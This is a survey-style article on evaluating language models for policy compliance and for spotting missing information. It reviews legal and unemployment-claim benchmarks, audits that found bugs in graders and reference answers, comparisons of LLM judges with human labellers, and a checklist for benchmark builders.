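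The best models may have little difficulty following an interpretation they are given. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles whose answers depend on how the reader interprets "not". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed all four stated interpretations perfectly on the main set, while the strongest open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the interpretation. When the prompt didn't specify an interpretation, the two frontier models agreed with each other on all 120 puzzles. They seem to share a default, so a benchmark with a different unstated convention would mark both wrong.

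### Unemployment claims in Colorado

Afane and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them the training materials and guidance it uses for its own adjudicators. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits. Of these, 111 contain enough information for an answer, and the other 139 lack one to four critical facts. The researchers gave four AI systems each question along with the relevant statutes, regulations and guidance.

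The researchers first used a short prompt, then tried longer instructions on three of the systems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For an incomplete case, the correct answer is "inconclusive".

| System | Complete, short prompt | Incomplete, short prompt | Complete, long prompt | Incomplete, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
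| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM (Google's document tool) | 90 | 8 | not tested | not tested |

With the short prompt, the systems averaged 15% on incomplete cases. Cases missing one fact were the hardest. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM recognised only 7% of them. GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of cases missing four facts. Sonnet 4.5 ruled the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

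The 15% is partly a result of the prompt, which called for a "clear determination" without listing "inconclusive" as a possible answer or including a convention for unproved requirements. Sonnet 4.5 may have treated these as unmet, which would explain many of its refusals. The result still matters, since an agency employee might well write a similar prompt, but it is weak evidence that the models couldn't recognise the gaps.

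The long prompt contained instructions to answer "inconclusive" and name the missing fact when a critical fact was missing, and to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify unless the case indicated otherwise. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 identified 90% of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete cases fell by 17 percentage points. Afane and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between deciding and deferring. The trade-off was much smaller for Gemini 3, whose accuracy on complete cases fell by two points, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case.

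Their own method, SPEC, first retrieves the relevant passages of law and guidance. One model call then turns them into a checklist of requirements. A second call compares the checklist with the facts, marks each requirement as satisfied or unaddressed, and judges whether each gap is critical. A third call reviews that work and can overturn it. SPEC issues a ruling only if no critical gap remains. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the missing information. For the $260 hotel, the checklist would include the approval, the second call would mark it as unaddressed, and SPEC would withhold the ruling.

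SPEC was right on 89% of both the complete and the incomplete cases. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, which had recognised only 44% of the incomplete cases with the long prompt. Accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 75% when the researchers merged all three calls into one, and to 70% when they merged only the second and third. The 70% result suggests that an independent review catches many of the gaps.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones may need less help. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for programming and database tasks with missing requirements, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67, while Claude Opus 4.6, which once led, scores 38.33. The leaderboard doesn't label the measure it uses for the ranking. The Colorado cases are also simpler than real claims. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that an actual file is more likely to contain a vague statement or two conflicting accounts than to be missing a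 fact entirely.

### What a model gains by always flagging

Of the Colorado cases, 56% are incomplete, so a program that always answered "inconclusive" would be 56% accurate, which is better than all four systems did with the short prompt. Its flag recall would be 1.00, higher than SPEC's. But its flag precision would be only 0.56, and its accuracy on complete cases would be zero.

The next table adds a very cautious method, in which GPT-5.2 explored several lines of reasoning while looking for gaps. The precision figures for the three real methods are minimums, calculated from the published accuracies by assuming that every error on a complete case was an unnecessary flag. The last column estimates overall accuracy if 87% of cases were incomplete.

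| Method | Flag recall | Flag precision | Accuracy, complete cases | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy if 87% are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "inconclusive" | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2, several lines of reasoning | 0.96 | 0.72 or more | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2, long prompt | 0.90 | 0.78 or more | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| SPEC | 0.89 | 0.91 or more | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

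Accuracy on complete cases gives the clearest warning that a model flags every case as incomplete, because such a model scores zero on it whatever the mix of cases. The model's precision equals the share of cases that are incomplete, so if that share were 87%, its precision would be 0.87, which looks respectable.

Afane and colleagues cite a study in which human adjudicators sought more facts on 87% of unemployment claims, and they argue that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger in real use. Its advantage over the systems that rarely deferred would be larger, but SPEC would be only two points more accurate than always asking and slightly less accurate than the very cautious method.

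The choice between SPEC and the cautious method depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Out of 100 such claims, SPEC would rule too early on about 10 and make about one error on a complete claim. The cautious method would rule too early on about 3 and make about 6 errors on complete claims. If those errors are all unnecessary questions, the cautious method is better unless an unnecessary question does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a premature ruling. That seems unlikely in unemployment cases, where a premature refusal can leave somebody without income. However, adjudicators may sometimes ask for facts that turn out not to matter, and if so, fewer than 87% of claims are really undecidable.

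Models can also be compared at the same rate of unnecessary flags, so that one doesn't appear better at noticing gaps simply because it abstains more often. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions about court rulings, some of which lack the correct option. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 62.2% of the questions with no correct option and abstained unnecessarily on 4.2% of the others. The specialised model pplx-decider returns probabilities, so its threshold could be adjusted to give the same 4.2% rate. At that setting, it recognised 57.7% of the questions with no correct option.

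### Legal questions in Singapore

The largest recent test of this kind is SG-LegalClarify, which Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released in November. According to Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions on ten areas of Singapore law. They left decisive information out of 760 of them and also wrote complete versions of those 760, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. For example, someone caught speeding on an expressway asks what penalty to expect. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points.

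The model can ask a simulated user for the missing facts before it answers. A panel of three LLM judges then checks the response against criteria that experts wrote for the questions (12,546 criteria in total). The criteria cover whether the model identified the issues, recalled the right law, applied it to the facts and reached the right conclusion.

Without web search, the best of 19 models met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria, and the average was 53.8%. Web search raised these figures to 77.8% and 63.0%. These scores combine several abilities, so the results on asking questions are more relevant here. Without web search, the models asked no questions in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts, and asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete ones. When facts were missing, the models asked, on average, about only 39% of the facts the experts considered relevant.

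If the 340 questions without an incomplete version count as complete, the two rates imply that models asked for information in about 464 of the 760 incomplete scenarios and 308 of the 1,100 complete ones. About 60% of the scenarios in which they asked would then be incomplete, compared with 41% for a model that always asked. On average, then, the models can tell complete and incomplete questions apart, but not very well. The strongest of the 19 models may do much better than the average.

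Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion in only 55.6% of trials, a wrong one in 32.1%, and none in the rest. One likely cause is that the models had to remember or look up the law. Even with web search, they met only 56.5% of the criteria for recalling the right rules. Comparing these trials with versions of the same questions that include every fact would show how many wrong conclusions came from getting the law wrong and how many from mishandling the user's replies.

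### Which response to score

A benchmark can require anything from just a missing-information flag to a full conditional ruling. The responses below are all reasonable answers to the $260 claim, but some show more about the model than others.

| Response | What the grader needs | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| "This cannot be decided yet." | The reference ruling | The model thinks the receipt is missing |
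| "The claim doesn't mention prior approval." | A list of decisive missing facts | The model would refuse the claim even with approval |
| "Did a manager approve this price before the trip?" | A simulated employee who can answer | The model ignores the reply |
| "Pay $260 if a manager approved it before the trip, and $200 if not." | The ruling for each possible fact | The model would ask the employee something else |

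Bare flags are the easiest to score, and the Colorado accuracy figures measure these. SPEC outputs a list of missing information, but its score doesn't depend on whether the list is right. A model can correctly flag that information is missing but be wrong about what is missing, as happened in tests by Zhao and colleagues with the applicant whose father had lost a leg.

A model can also identify a missing fact and then answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a response identifies the missing condition and whether it withholds an answer. A compliance test should do the same, because the two failures need different remedies. A model that misses the gap may need a checklist, while one that identifies it and rules anyway needs something to stop it from issuing the ruling.

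Scoring a question is harder because the same question can be worded in many ways. ShARC counts the words and phrases that the model's question shares with a reference question. "Did your boss sign off on the room before you left?" would score poorly against "Was the higher cost approved by a manager before the trip?", although an employee would give both the same answer. If a simulated user answers the model's question, the grader can instead check whether the question obtained the missing fact.

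The simulated user must not reveal the missing fact in reply to a vague question. If the model asks "Can you tell me more about the trip?" and the simulated employee mentions the manager's approval, the model gets credit for a question that might not get the same answer from a real person. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultations in China, tested its simulated client for this on 72 cases. Legal experts wrote a direct question about a missing fact, an indirect question in everyday language, and a broad question that only mentioned the legal topic. They also repeated the direct question after removing the fact from the client's information, to see whether the client would make up an answer. The broad questions rarely revealed hidden facts, as the designers intended.

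Scale Labs calculates precision, recall and F1 for the questions an agent asks, so an agent that asks fifty questions about every task scores badly even if it finds all the gaps. In Scale Labs' first reported results, GPT-5.3-Codex had 56% precision and 18% recall, while GLM-5.1 had 23% precision and 42% recall. An employee would probably find GPT-5.3-Codex less annoying, but it would more often base its ruling on a guess.

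A conditional ruling is the most informative response when one fact is missing, because it shows that the model can identify the fact that matters and how it changes the outcome. It becomes unwieldy when several facts are missing. Three unknown yes-or-no facts have eight combinations, and a claimant would rather answer three questions than read eight rulings. A conditional ruling also leaves the claimant to decide whether the condition holds, which is risky if, for example, the condition is approval before the trip and the claimant might count one that came after it.

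Test makers can get much of the same information from short answers by using three versions of each case. One version of the $260 claim says a manager approved the price before the trip, another says no manager did, and the third doesn't mention approval. If the convention treats unstated facts as unknown, the model should approve the first claim, refuse to pay the second in full, and ask about approval in the third. It gets credit only if all three answers are right, so a model that flags every claim would score zero despite having perfect flag recall.

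## Audits that found errors in the tests themselves

In November 2026, Xiao and Cai published their audit of nine benchmarks, in which they looked for faults in the prompts, reference rulings, programs and graders. Six appeared in earlier sections: RuleArena, OpenExempt, DeonticBench, LegalBench, ShARC and ConditionalQA. The other three, PolicyGuardBench, TheAgentCompany and WorkArena++, test AI agents that browse the web or do office work.

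The auditors worked from fixed copies of the files each benchmark had released. They reported a fault only if they had a specific case that showed it, a control or source passage that confirmed it, and an explanation of how it affected the scoring. They also collected answers from three current models, Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B. They scored the same answers before and after some of the repairs, so any change in the scores came from the benchmark.

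### A tax program that skips an instruction

Each of the 300 tax cases in RuleArena includes the tax forms and their instructions. Line 22 of the main form tells the taxpayer to subtract credits from tax, and to enter zero if the result is negative. The reference program does the subtraction but omits the zero floor:

program: amount = (tax − credits) + other taxes − payments

form: amount = max(0, tax − credits) + other taxes − payments

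A positive amount is tax owed and a negative amount is a refund. In one case the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, which leaves −$1,090. Other taxes exceed payments by $703. Under the form's rules, the −$1,090 counts as zero, so the taxpayer owes $703. The program instead adds the −$1,090 to the $703, which gives a refund of $387. Haiku 5.5 answered $703 and was marked wrong.

Restoring the floor changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. The table shows how many of each model's answers matched.

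| Model | Original references | Corrected references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

Haiku's lead over Gemma fell from 14 cases to 4, because Gemma had lost more marks than Haiku for following the form. Luna's lead over Haiku grew from 32 cases to 37. The order of the models stayed the same, but the original scores were misleading about the gaps between them.

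The correction changes 3 of the 100 easiest cases, 11 of the middle 100 and 13 of the hardest 100, which limits how wrong older results can be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 32% on the easiest cases could move by at most 3 percentage points, so it would still be low. The 19% that o1-preview scored on the hardest cases could move by up to 13 points.

An answer can match the corrected reference even when the model made a mistake. In one case Gemma added up five credits and got $8,841, when the right total was $7,841. Both totals are larger than the tax of $6,382, so line 22 is zero either way and the final answer matched. The corrected program isn't fully reliable either, because in all 300 cases it assumes zero for one input that the supplied forms don't provide.

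### Wrong programs with accepted outputs

Dou and colleagues kept a DeonticBench program only if its output matched the label, but that check can't catch two errors that cancel out.

In one tax case, Alice's father Bob is her dependant, so she should get $4,000 in exemptions, $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for him. The program omits her own exemption but counts Bob twice, because two separate facts each establish that he is a dependant. The total is still $4,000, and the benchmark accepts the resulting tax of $25,055. When Xiao and Cai removed only the duplicate fact, the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax rose to an incorrect $25,675.

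Another program checks whether a couple with a taxable income of $42,876 owes $7,208 in tax, and correctly returns yes. But three of its tax brackets have an upper limit and no lower limit, so two higher brackets also apply to this couple. The program can therefore also derive a tax of $5,820 or $964, and would have returned yes for either amount.

The audit found discrepancies in 20 of the 618 programs it covered. Seven of these programs go wrong on the released case. In the other thirteen, the code departs from the written rules, but the auditors didn't show that this affects the answer to the released case. They found no grounds for changing any of the labels, so accuracy scores based on those labels remain valid. Training a model on the programs or running them on new cases is riskier. For example, Alice's program would give her no exemption if she had no dependants.

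### Graders that misread answers

LegalBench includes 96 test questions about how much tax somebody owes. Its grader deletes commas and decimal points from the answer, reads the first run of digits as a whole number, and accepts it if:

|number / (reference + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

This is meant to accept any amount within about 10% of the reference. Deleting the decimal point, however, makes an answer with cents a hundred times too large. With a reference of $259,487, the grader gives these results:

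| Answer | Number the grader reads | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 259487 | 259,487 | Yes |
| $259,487.00 | 25,948,700 | No |
| $2,594.87 | 259,487 | Yes |

The formula also fails when the reference is zero, because it then accepts only numbers between 0.09 and 0.11, which rules out every whole number, including zero. Four of the 96 questions have a reference of zero, so a model that copied every reference answer would be marked correct on only 92.

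The three models usually gave cents. Xiao and Cai repaired the grader in two steps and rescored the same answers:

| Model | Original grader | Decimal points kept | Zero also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 87 | 91 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 83 | 87 |

Luna went from first place to last, although differences this small could easily be chance. The increase depends on how often a model writes cents, so a model that answered in whole dollars would have lost little. A user had publicly reported the decimal problem in September 2026.

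The repaired scores are less impressive than they look, because the auditors kept the 10% tolerance. With a reference of $259,487, the grader accepts anything from about $233,500 to $285,400. That range is far too wide for a tax return, since a model could use the wrong bracket and still pass.

The ConditionalQA grader has a different fault. It averages only over the questions for which a model submitted an answer. If a perfect model gets one of the 285 development questions wrong, its score drops to 284/285, but if it leaves the question out, its score stays at 100%. The auditors required answers in a structured format, and badly formatted answers became missing ones. Haiku had none of these, Luna had 24 and Gemma had 53. Gemma's average exact-match score was 58.0% over the 232 answers it submitted. Counting the missing answers as zero gives:

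58.0% × 232/285 = 47.2%

Under the revised grader, Gemma fell from first to last among the three models on a second score, which gives credit for overlapping words. The original grader had in effect given it credit for failing to produce a readable answer. Published results may be unaffected, since eight complete sets of answers from an earlier paper scored the same under both versions of the grader.

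RuleArena's graders have smaller faults. In one tax case, Haiku wrote that the total tax owed was $0 because payments covered it, and concluded that the taxpayer had overpaid by $16,387. The grader takes the first amount it finds, so it recorded the answer as $0. In the basketball cases, the grader's list of recognised rules lacks nine of the identifiers in the reference citations. These come up in 46 of the 216 cases, and a model that uses those rules gets no credit. The basketball recall figures that Zhou and colleagues published are therefore probably a little too low, though nobody has measured by how much.

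### Graders that don't check the ruling

A grader can read an answer correctly and still not check the part that matters. In one task from TheAgentCompany, which tests AI agents on office work, three departments each have $10,000 to spend on equipment. The agent must tell each manager the total cost of their requests and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote four sets of replies and ran them through the official grader:

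| Replies to the managers | Score |
|---|---|
| Right totals, right budget rulings | 1.00 |
| Right totals, no budget rulings | 1.00 |
| Right totals, every budget ruling reversed | 1.00 |
| One total wrong by a dollar, right budget rulings | 0.25 |

The grader searches each chat for the expected total but not for the ruling, so an agent could tell a manager that $18,780 fits within a $10,000 budget and still get full marks.

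WorkArena++, another test of office tasks, has a similar fault. In one task the agent must schedule requests no more than an hour apart. The grader applies the one-hour limit only to tasks of the type "tight", and this task has the type "tight priority", so the limit becomes 24 hours. The grader accepted a test schedule with a two-hour gap. Both of these checks used replies and schedules that the auditors wrote, so they don't show how often real agents benefit from these faults.

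### Identical cases with opposite labels

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolicyGuardBench, a set of 59,997 pairs, each consisting of a rule and a list of the actions a web agent took. The model being tested must decide whether the agent broke the rule. The researchers labelled some pairs by hand, then had a language model, gpt-oss-120B, label the rest in the same way and flag doubtful cases for people to review.

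Xiao and Cai grouped the pairs whose full text was identical and found 279 groups containing both labels. In one, the rule bans access to account pages in the admin system when the risk is high. The agent clicked "REPORTS" and then took an action recorded only as unknown. One copy is labeled "violation" and the other "no violation". The summary may have left out a detail that distinguished the two, or one of the labels may be wrong. If a detail is missing, the right ruling is "cannot be decided yet", which the benchmark doesn't offer.

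These conflicts make a perfect score impossible. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text must disagree with some of the labels in every conflicting group. Its best option is to choose the more common label, so the fewest disagreements it can have in a group is:

minimum = smaller of (number of "violation" labels, number of "no violation" labels)

The strict version of the benchmark puts all records from the same browsing session in either the training set or the test set. Its test set has 60 conflicting groups, which contain 143 of the 11,545 records. Together, these groups force at least 61 disagreements, so the highest possible accuracy is 99.5%.

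Half a percentage point matters little when the best models score about 90%. Wen and colleagues' own check raises a larger concern. People relabelled 287 of the pairs and agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time. If that sample is typical, a model that always agreed with those people would score only about 90%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.5%, the paper's own small model 90.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 89.8%. These models may be close to the limit of what the labels can measure, and their ranking means very little. The paper's own model also has an advantage, because it was trained on labels from the same process and may have learned the labelling model's tendencies.

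ShARC has the same fault on a much smaller scale. In one pair of identical cases, somebody in Minnesota who plans to study nursing asks whether they qualify for a benefit for Native American students. One reference answer is "No" and the other is a question about whether the person is Native American. The fact that explains the "No" is in a field that is not part of the model's input. Five records in the training and development data have this problem, and none of the 8,276 test records do.

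Some reference answers are also unsupported because they depend on a convention that the prompt leaves out. In one of RuleArena's baggage cases, a first-class passenger checks four bags, two of which can have complimentary status. One bag weighs 69 pounds, and its surcharge is $30 with complimentary status and $100 without it. The reference program gives the status to the bags that save the most money, although the prompt doesn't mention minimising the cost, and its total is $949. A model that gave the status to a different pair could apply every listed fee correctly and get $1,019.

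This may partly explain why example programs helped o3 so much with the baggage cases in DeonticBench. If the examples show how to assign the bags, part of that gain came from learning a convention that the policy doesn't state.

### Wrong amounts presented as solved steps

Some OpenExempt tasks give the model reference answers to earlier steps, such as the most that each exemption can protect for each possession. In one case, the prompt limits an exemption to $4,450 for a car worth $8,200, but the final reference answer uses the same exemption to protect the whole $8,200. The benchmark's notes allow a married couple to claim this exemption twice, up to $8,900, but the program for the earlier step claims it only once. Conflicts like this occur in 33 of the 100 cases in that part of the benchmark, and running the program again doesn't reveal them.

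To find out whether the wrong amounts affect models, Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of the cases. They asked for the smallest total value that a couple would have to leave unprotected under the federal exemptions, and added assumptions about ownership and eligibility so that each case had one right answer. Each model answered every case three times, once with the released amounts in the prompt, once with corrected amounts, and once with no amounts. The table shows how many of the 69 answers were right.

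| Amounts in the prompt | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 50 | 66 | 65 |
| Corrected | 68 | 68 | 64 |
| None | 69 | 69 | 69 |

Haiku was the most affected. In one case, a couple has a car worth $54,990 and can apply $30,850 of a general allowance to it. Haiku used the released amount, $4,450, as the limit of the vehicle exemption and calculated 54,990 − 4,450 − 30,850 = $19,690. When given the corrected amount, or no amount, it used $8,900 and got the right answer, $15,240. Before running the models, the auditors had identified 19 cases in which treating the released amounts as limits would change the answer. Sixteen of Haiku's 19 mistakes were in those cases.

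Haiku's results support the suspicion that wrong amounts helped cause the decline Servantez and colleagues saw when their prompts included earlier answers. The wrong amounts probably weren't the whole cause, because Gemma did no better with corrected amounts than with the released ones, and every model did best with none. Each model answered each prompt only once, so differences of one or two cases mean little.

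### When old answers can be rescored

After fixing a fault in a benchmark, its makers can reuse the models' existing answers if the fix leaves the prompt exactly the same. If it changes the policy, the case or the question, the models have to answer again because their old answers were to a different task.

| Repair | Does the prompt change? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Add the zero floor to RuleArena's tax program | No | Rescore |
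| Keep decimal points in LegalBench's grader | No | Rescore |
| Count missing ConditionalQA answers as zero | No | Rescore |
| Restore the missing tax rates in a LegalBench prompt | Yes | Collect new answers |
| Tell the model to minimise the baggage cost | Yes | Collect new answers |
| Remove PolicyGuardBench's conflicting groups | No | Rescore, and report how many cases are left |

The conflicting groups can't simply be relabeled, because nobody has established which label is right. Removing them changes the mix of cases, so scores from before and after the removal aren't directly comparable.

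Changing the policy to fit the reference answers corrects a test only for new runs. SOP-Bench, which Xiao and Cai examined in addition to the nine benchmarks, tests agents on operating procedures, including one for abuse of a referral scheme. One account in that test had four points for "no violation" and three for misleading advertising. The written rule was to act on the category with the most points, which meant taking no action, but the reference answer was to close the account. The maintainers then amended the rule to put categories that require closure first, which they described as a clarification, and all 200 reference answers now match it. A model that was given the old rule and took no action was right, but rescoring its answer against the same reference would still mark it wrong.

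Rescoring also requires that someone saved the full answers. A table of old LegalBench scores doesn't show which rejected answers had the right amount followed by cents.

### Contract labels that don't follow from the policy

Labels that don't follow from their policy are harder to find when each case appears only once than in PolicyGuardBench, where repeated text exposes the conflicts. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, tried to find such labels automatically. Their benchmark, also released in November, tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses. One task is to build an agent that reviews commercial contracts against a company's policy and reports any violations. The 50 test contracts come from CUAD, an existing set with expert annotations.

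For this check, a model first lists the individual rules in the policy documents, with a word-for-word quotation for each. A program can then confirm that the quotations appear in the documents. Given the rules, the facts of the case and the label, a judge model classifies the label as following from the rules, contradicting them, or concerning something they don't cover. It also lists the rules that the label needs. The researchers remove those rules and run the judge model again. As a control, they also run it with the same number of rules removed at random.

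In the travel handbook, approval of the $180 hotel claim filed after 12 days should follow from the four rules. It should still follow if R2 and R4 are removed, but not if R1 and R3 are removed. If the judge still marked the approval as following without R1 and R3, it would be relying on its own idea of a reasonable expense claim.

| Task | Cases | Labels that follow from the policy |
|---|---|---|
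| Checking supplier invoices | 60 | 59 |
| Summarising customer calls | 50 | 34 |
| Reviewing contracts | 50 | 28 |

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the low figure for contracts to mismatched definitions. The labels are based on CUAD's definitions, but the policy given to the agent's builder defines the same terms more narrowly, so an agent that follows the policy closely will disagree with some of the labels.

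The figure of 28 could be wrong in either direction. Because the judge is given the label, it may be biased toward accepting a doubtful one, which would make 28 too high. The extracted list of rules may also be incomplete or wrong, which could make the figure too low. A lawyer who ruled on all 50 contracts from the policy alone, without seeing the labels, could resolve most of this uncertainty.

Results from human participants give the explanation some support. Two people each built an agent for the contract task, with help from an AI coding assistant. Both learned everything they needed about the client's requirements, but their agents scored only 0.66 and 0.43. Both agents for the invoice task, where nearly every label follows from the policy, scored 0.99. The comparison is only suggestive, because reviewing contracts may just be harder and part of the score is for quoting the right passages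 and explaining the violations. That part of the score also means that 56% (28 of 50) isn't a strict limit. One set of agents built by Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60%, even though the researchers counted only the worst of three agents on each contract.

### How far the findings reach

Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose files they could inspect and looked hardest where they suspected a problem. Their results show that particular faults exist, but can't give an error rate for a whole benchmark. Records they didn't flag may also contain errors. They didn't systematically re-evaluate published studies, so how much earlier results would change is mostly unknown.

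Some findings are much firmer than others. Anyone can rerun the tax program, feed the LegalBench grader an amount with cents or search for identical prompts, and should get the same result. The findings about what a policy means rest on readings that language models helped with, and no tax or legal experts checked them. Two models reviewed the proposed repairs independently, but they had already seen the suspected errors, which makes agreement more likely. The auditors did decide that some suspected errors weren't errors. In one ConditionalQA case, they considered changing a "yes" to a "no" because a court has to appoint the person, but kept the "yes" because needing a court's approval doesn't rule the person out.

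Measuring a test's error rate requires checking every case. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test tau2-bench. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. Some of the excluded answer keys contradict the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel. The maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. There is no reason to assume that other well-known benchmarks have as many faults.

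### A checklist for benchmark builders

Most of these faults would probably have come to light in simple tests before release. The cheapest ones come first.

1. **Give the grader every reference answer.** It should accept all of them. Then write the same answers with commas, cents and full sentences, and check that it still does.
2. **Give it bad answers.** Reverse the ruling, leave it out, or break one of the policy's limits. Each change should cost marks.
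3. **Count unreadable answers.** Keep every question in the total and report how many answers the grader couldn't read. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a grader that could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. It recommends a minimum of 95%.
4. **Search for identical prompts with different labels.** Compare only the text that the model will see.
5. **Change the facts and run the reference program again.** Removing Bob from Alice's tax case would have exposed both errors in her exemptions.
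6. **Have somebody write a second program from the policy alone.** Then reread the rules on which the two programs disagree.
7. **Have people rule on a sample using only the prompt.** They shouldn't see the reference rulings, and they should be able to answer that the policy doesn't settle the case.
8. **Check the detailed labels as well as the rulings.** For *ATBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, reviewers went through all 1,000 records before release. They changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts but 165 of the finer labels, such as the type of failure. Reference citations and lists of missing facts may well need the same attention.
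9. **Keep the full answers and number every version.** When somebody finds the next fault, it will then be clear which scores it affects and whether rescoring is enough.

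## Comparisons of automatic graders with human graders

An automatic grader can work as intended and still grade an answer differently from a careful human reader. How often this happens depends partly on whether the grader is a fixed program or an LLM judge, because the two take different inputs and make different mistakes.

### What programs and judges read

A program can grade the parts of an answer that have a fixed form, such as a ruling chosen from a list, an amount or a rule number. For the $260 hotel, it can check that the ruling is "cannot be decided yet" and that the citation includes R2. It grades the same answer the same way every time and costs almost nothing to run. But it checks only what somebody encoded, so it may reject a good question about the missing fact because of its wording.

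An LLM judge reads the whole answer and would probably recognise the model's question however it was worded. But nobody knows in advance exactly what standard the judge will apply. It may pass a wrong answer that is polite and fluent, or fail a good one that doesn't match its interpretation of the policy.

A judge also can't check what its prompt leaves out. In one experiment in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, by Sungbin Im, a model had to approve each change to a customer's order before an AI agent made it. The model saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation the order's status came at character 950, and the model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly citing a lack of confirmation of the status.

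### Four graders on the same conversations

Im's main experiment used the airline and retail tasks in tau2-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or orders. Four graders scored the same 2,160 conversations:

- **Native scoring**, the benchmark's own program, compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- **The event check**, a much simpler program, knows only whether the task calls for a change to the data, and compares that with whether a change happened.
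- **The judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the agent's actions, then answers pass or fail.
- **The judge with the policy** also receives the full policy document.

When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that native scoring failed.

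To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's verdict. They recorded whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. The table shows how often each grader's verdict matched each label, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge that graded only those 120 conversations.

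| Grader | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 0.818 | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| Event check | 0.766 | 0.595 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.584 | 0.672 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.599 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0.580 | 0.460 | 0.557 |
| Always "pass" | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.556 |

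On policy compliance, the four main graders scored between 0.595 and 0.672, while a program that called every conversation compliant would have scored 0.688. These differences are within the margin of error, so the graders did about as well as that program. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy did clearly worse.

The comparison is a little unfair to the graders, because each gave a single verdict on the whole conversation and Im compared that verdict with all three labels. Suppose an agent followed the policy but misunderstood the request. A grader that failed the conversation would be right overall but would be counted as wrong on the policy label. A grader asked only about the policy might do better.

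Adding the policy document made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol much stricter. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of these without the document and none with it. But it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that humans had labelled fully correct, up from 11 without the document. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh" had a similar effect in AIReg-Bench.

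The event check was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because it detects changes that the task didn't call for, and only conversations with such a change counted among the 11. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which humans labeled the decision about the data as wrong. The event check caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and native scoring caught 40. In most of the cases that the event check missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

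### Why the human labels converged

Policy compliance was the hardest question for the human graders too. Im and the colleague at first agreed on only 65.0% of conversations. They then met and narrowed the criterion, so that a conversation was compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes. After relabelling the conversations separately, they agreed on 74.2%.

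With the narrower criterion, annotators don't have to decide how much a corrected mistake should count. Suppose an assistant promises to reimburse the full $260, then notices R2 and asks whether a manager approved the price. One annotator may call this a violation and another a good recovery. If both consider only what the company finally paid, they have much less to disagree about.

Some of the convergence comes from chance agreement, though. Both annotators answered "compliant" more often the second time, and kappa barely changed, going from 0.317 to 0.306. Those figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 0.49 to 0.63, enough to account for the whole gain. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. The annotators clearly agreed on more conversations, but I doubt they got better at agreeing on which ones were violations.

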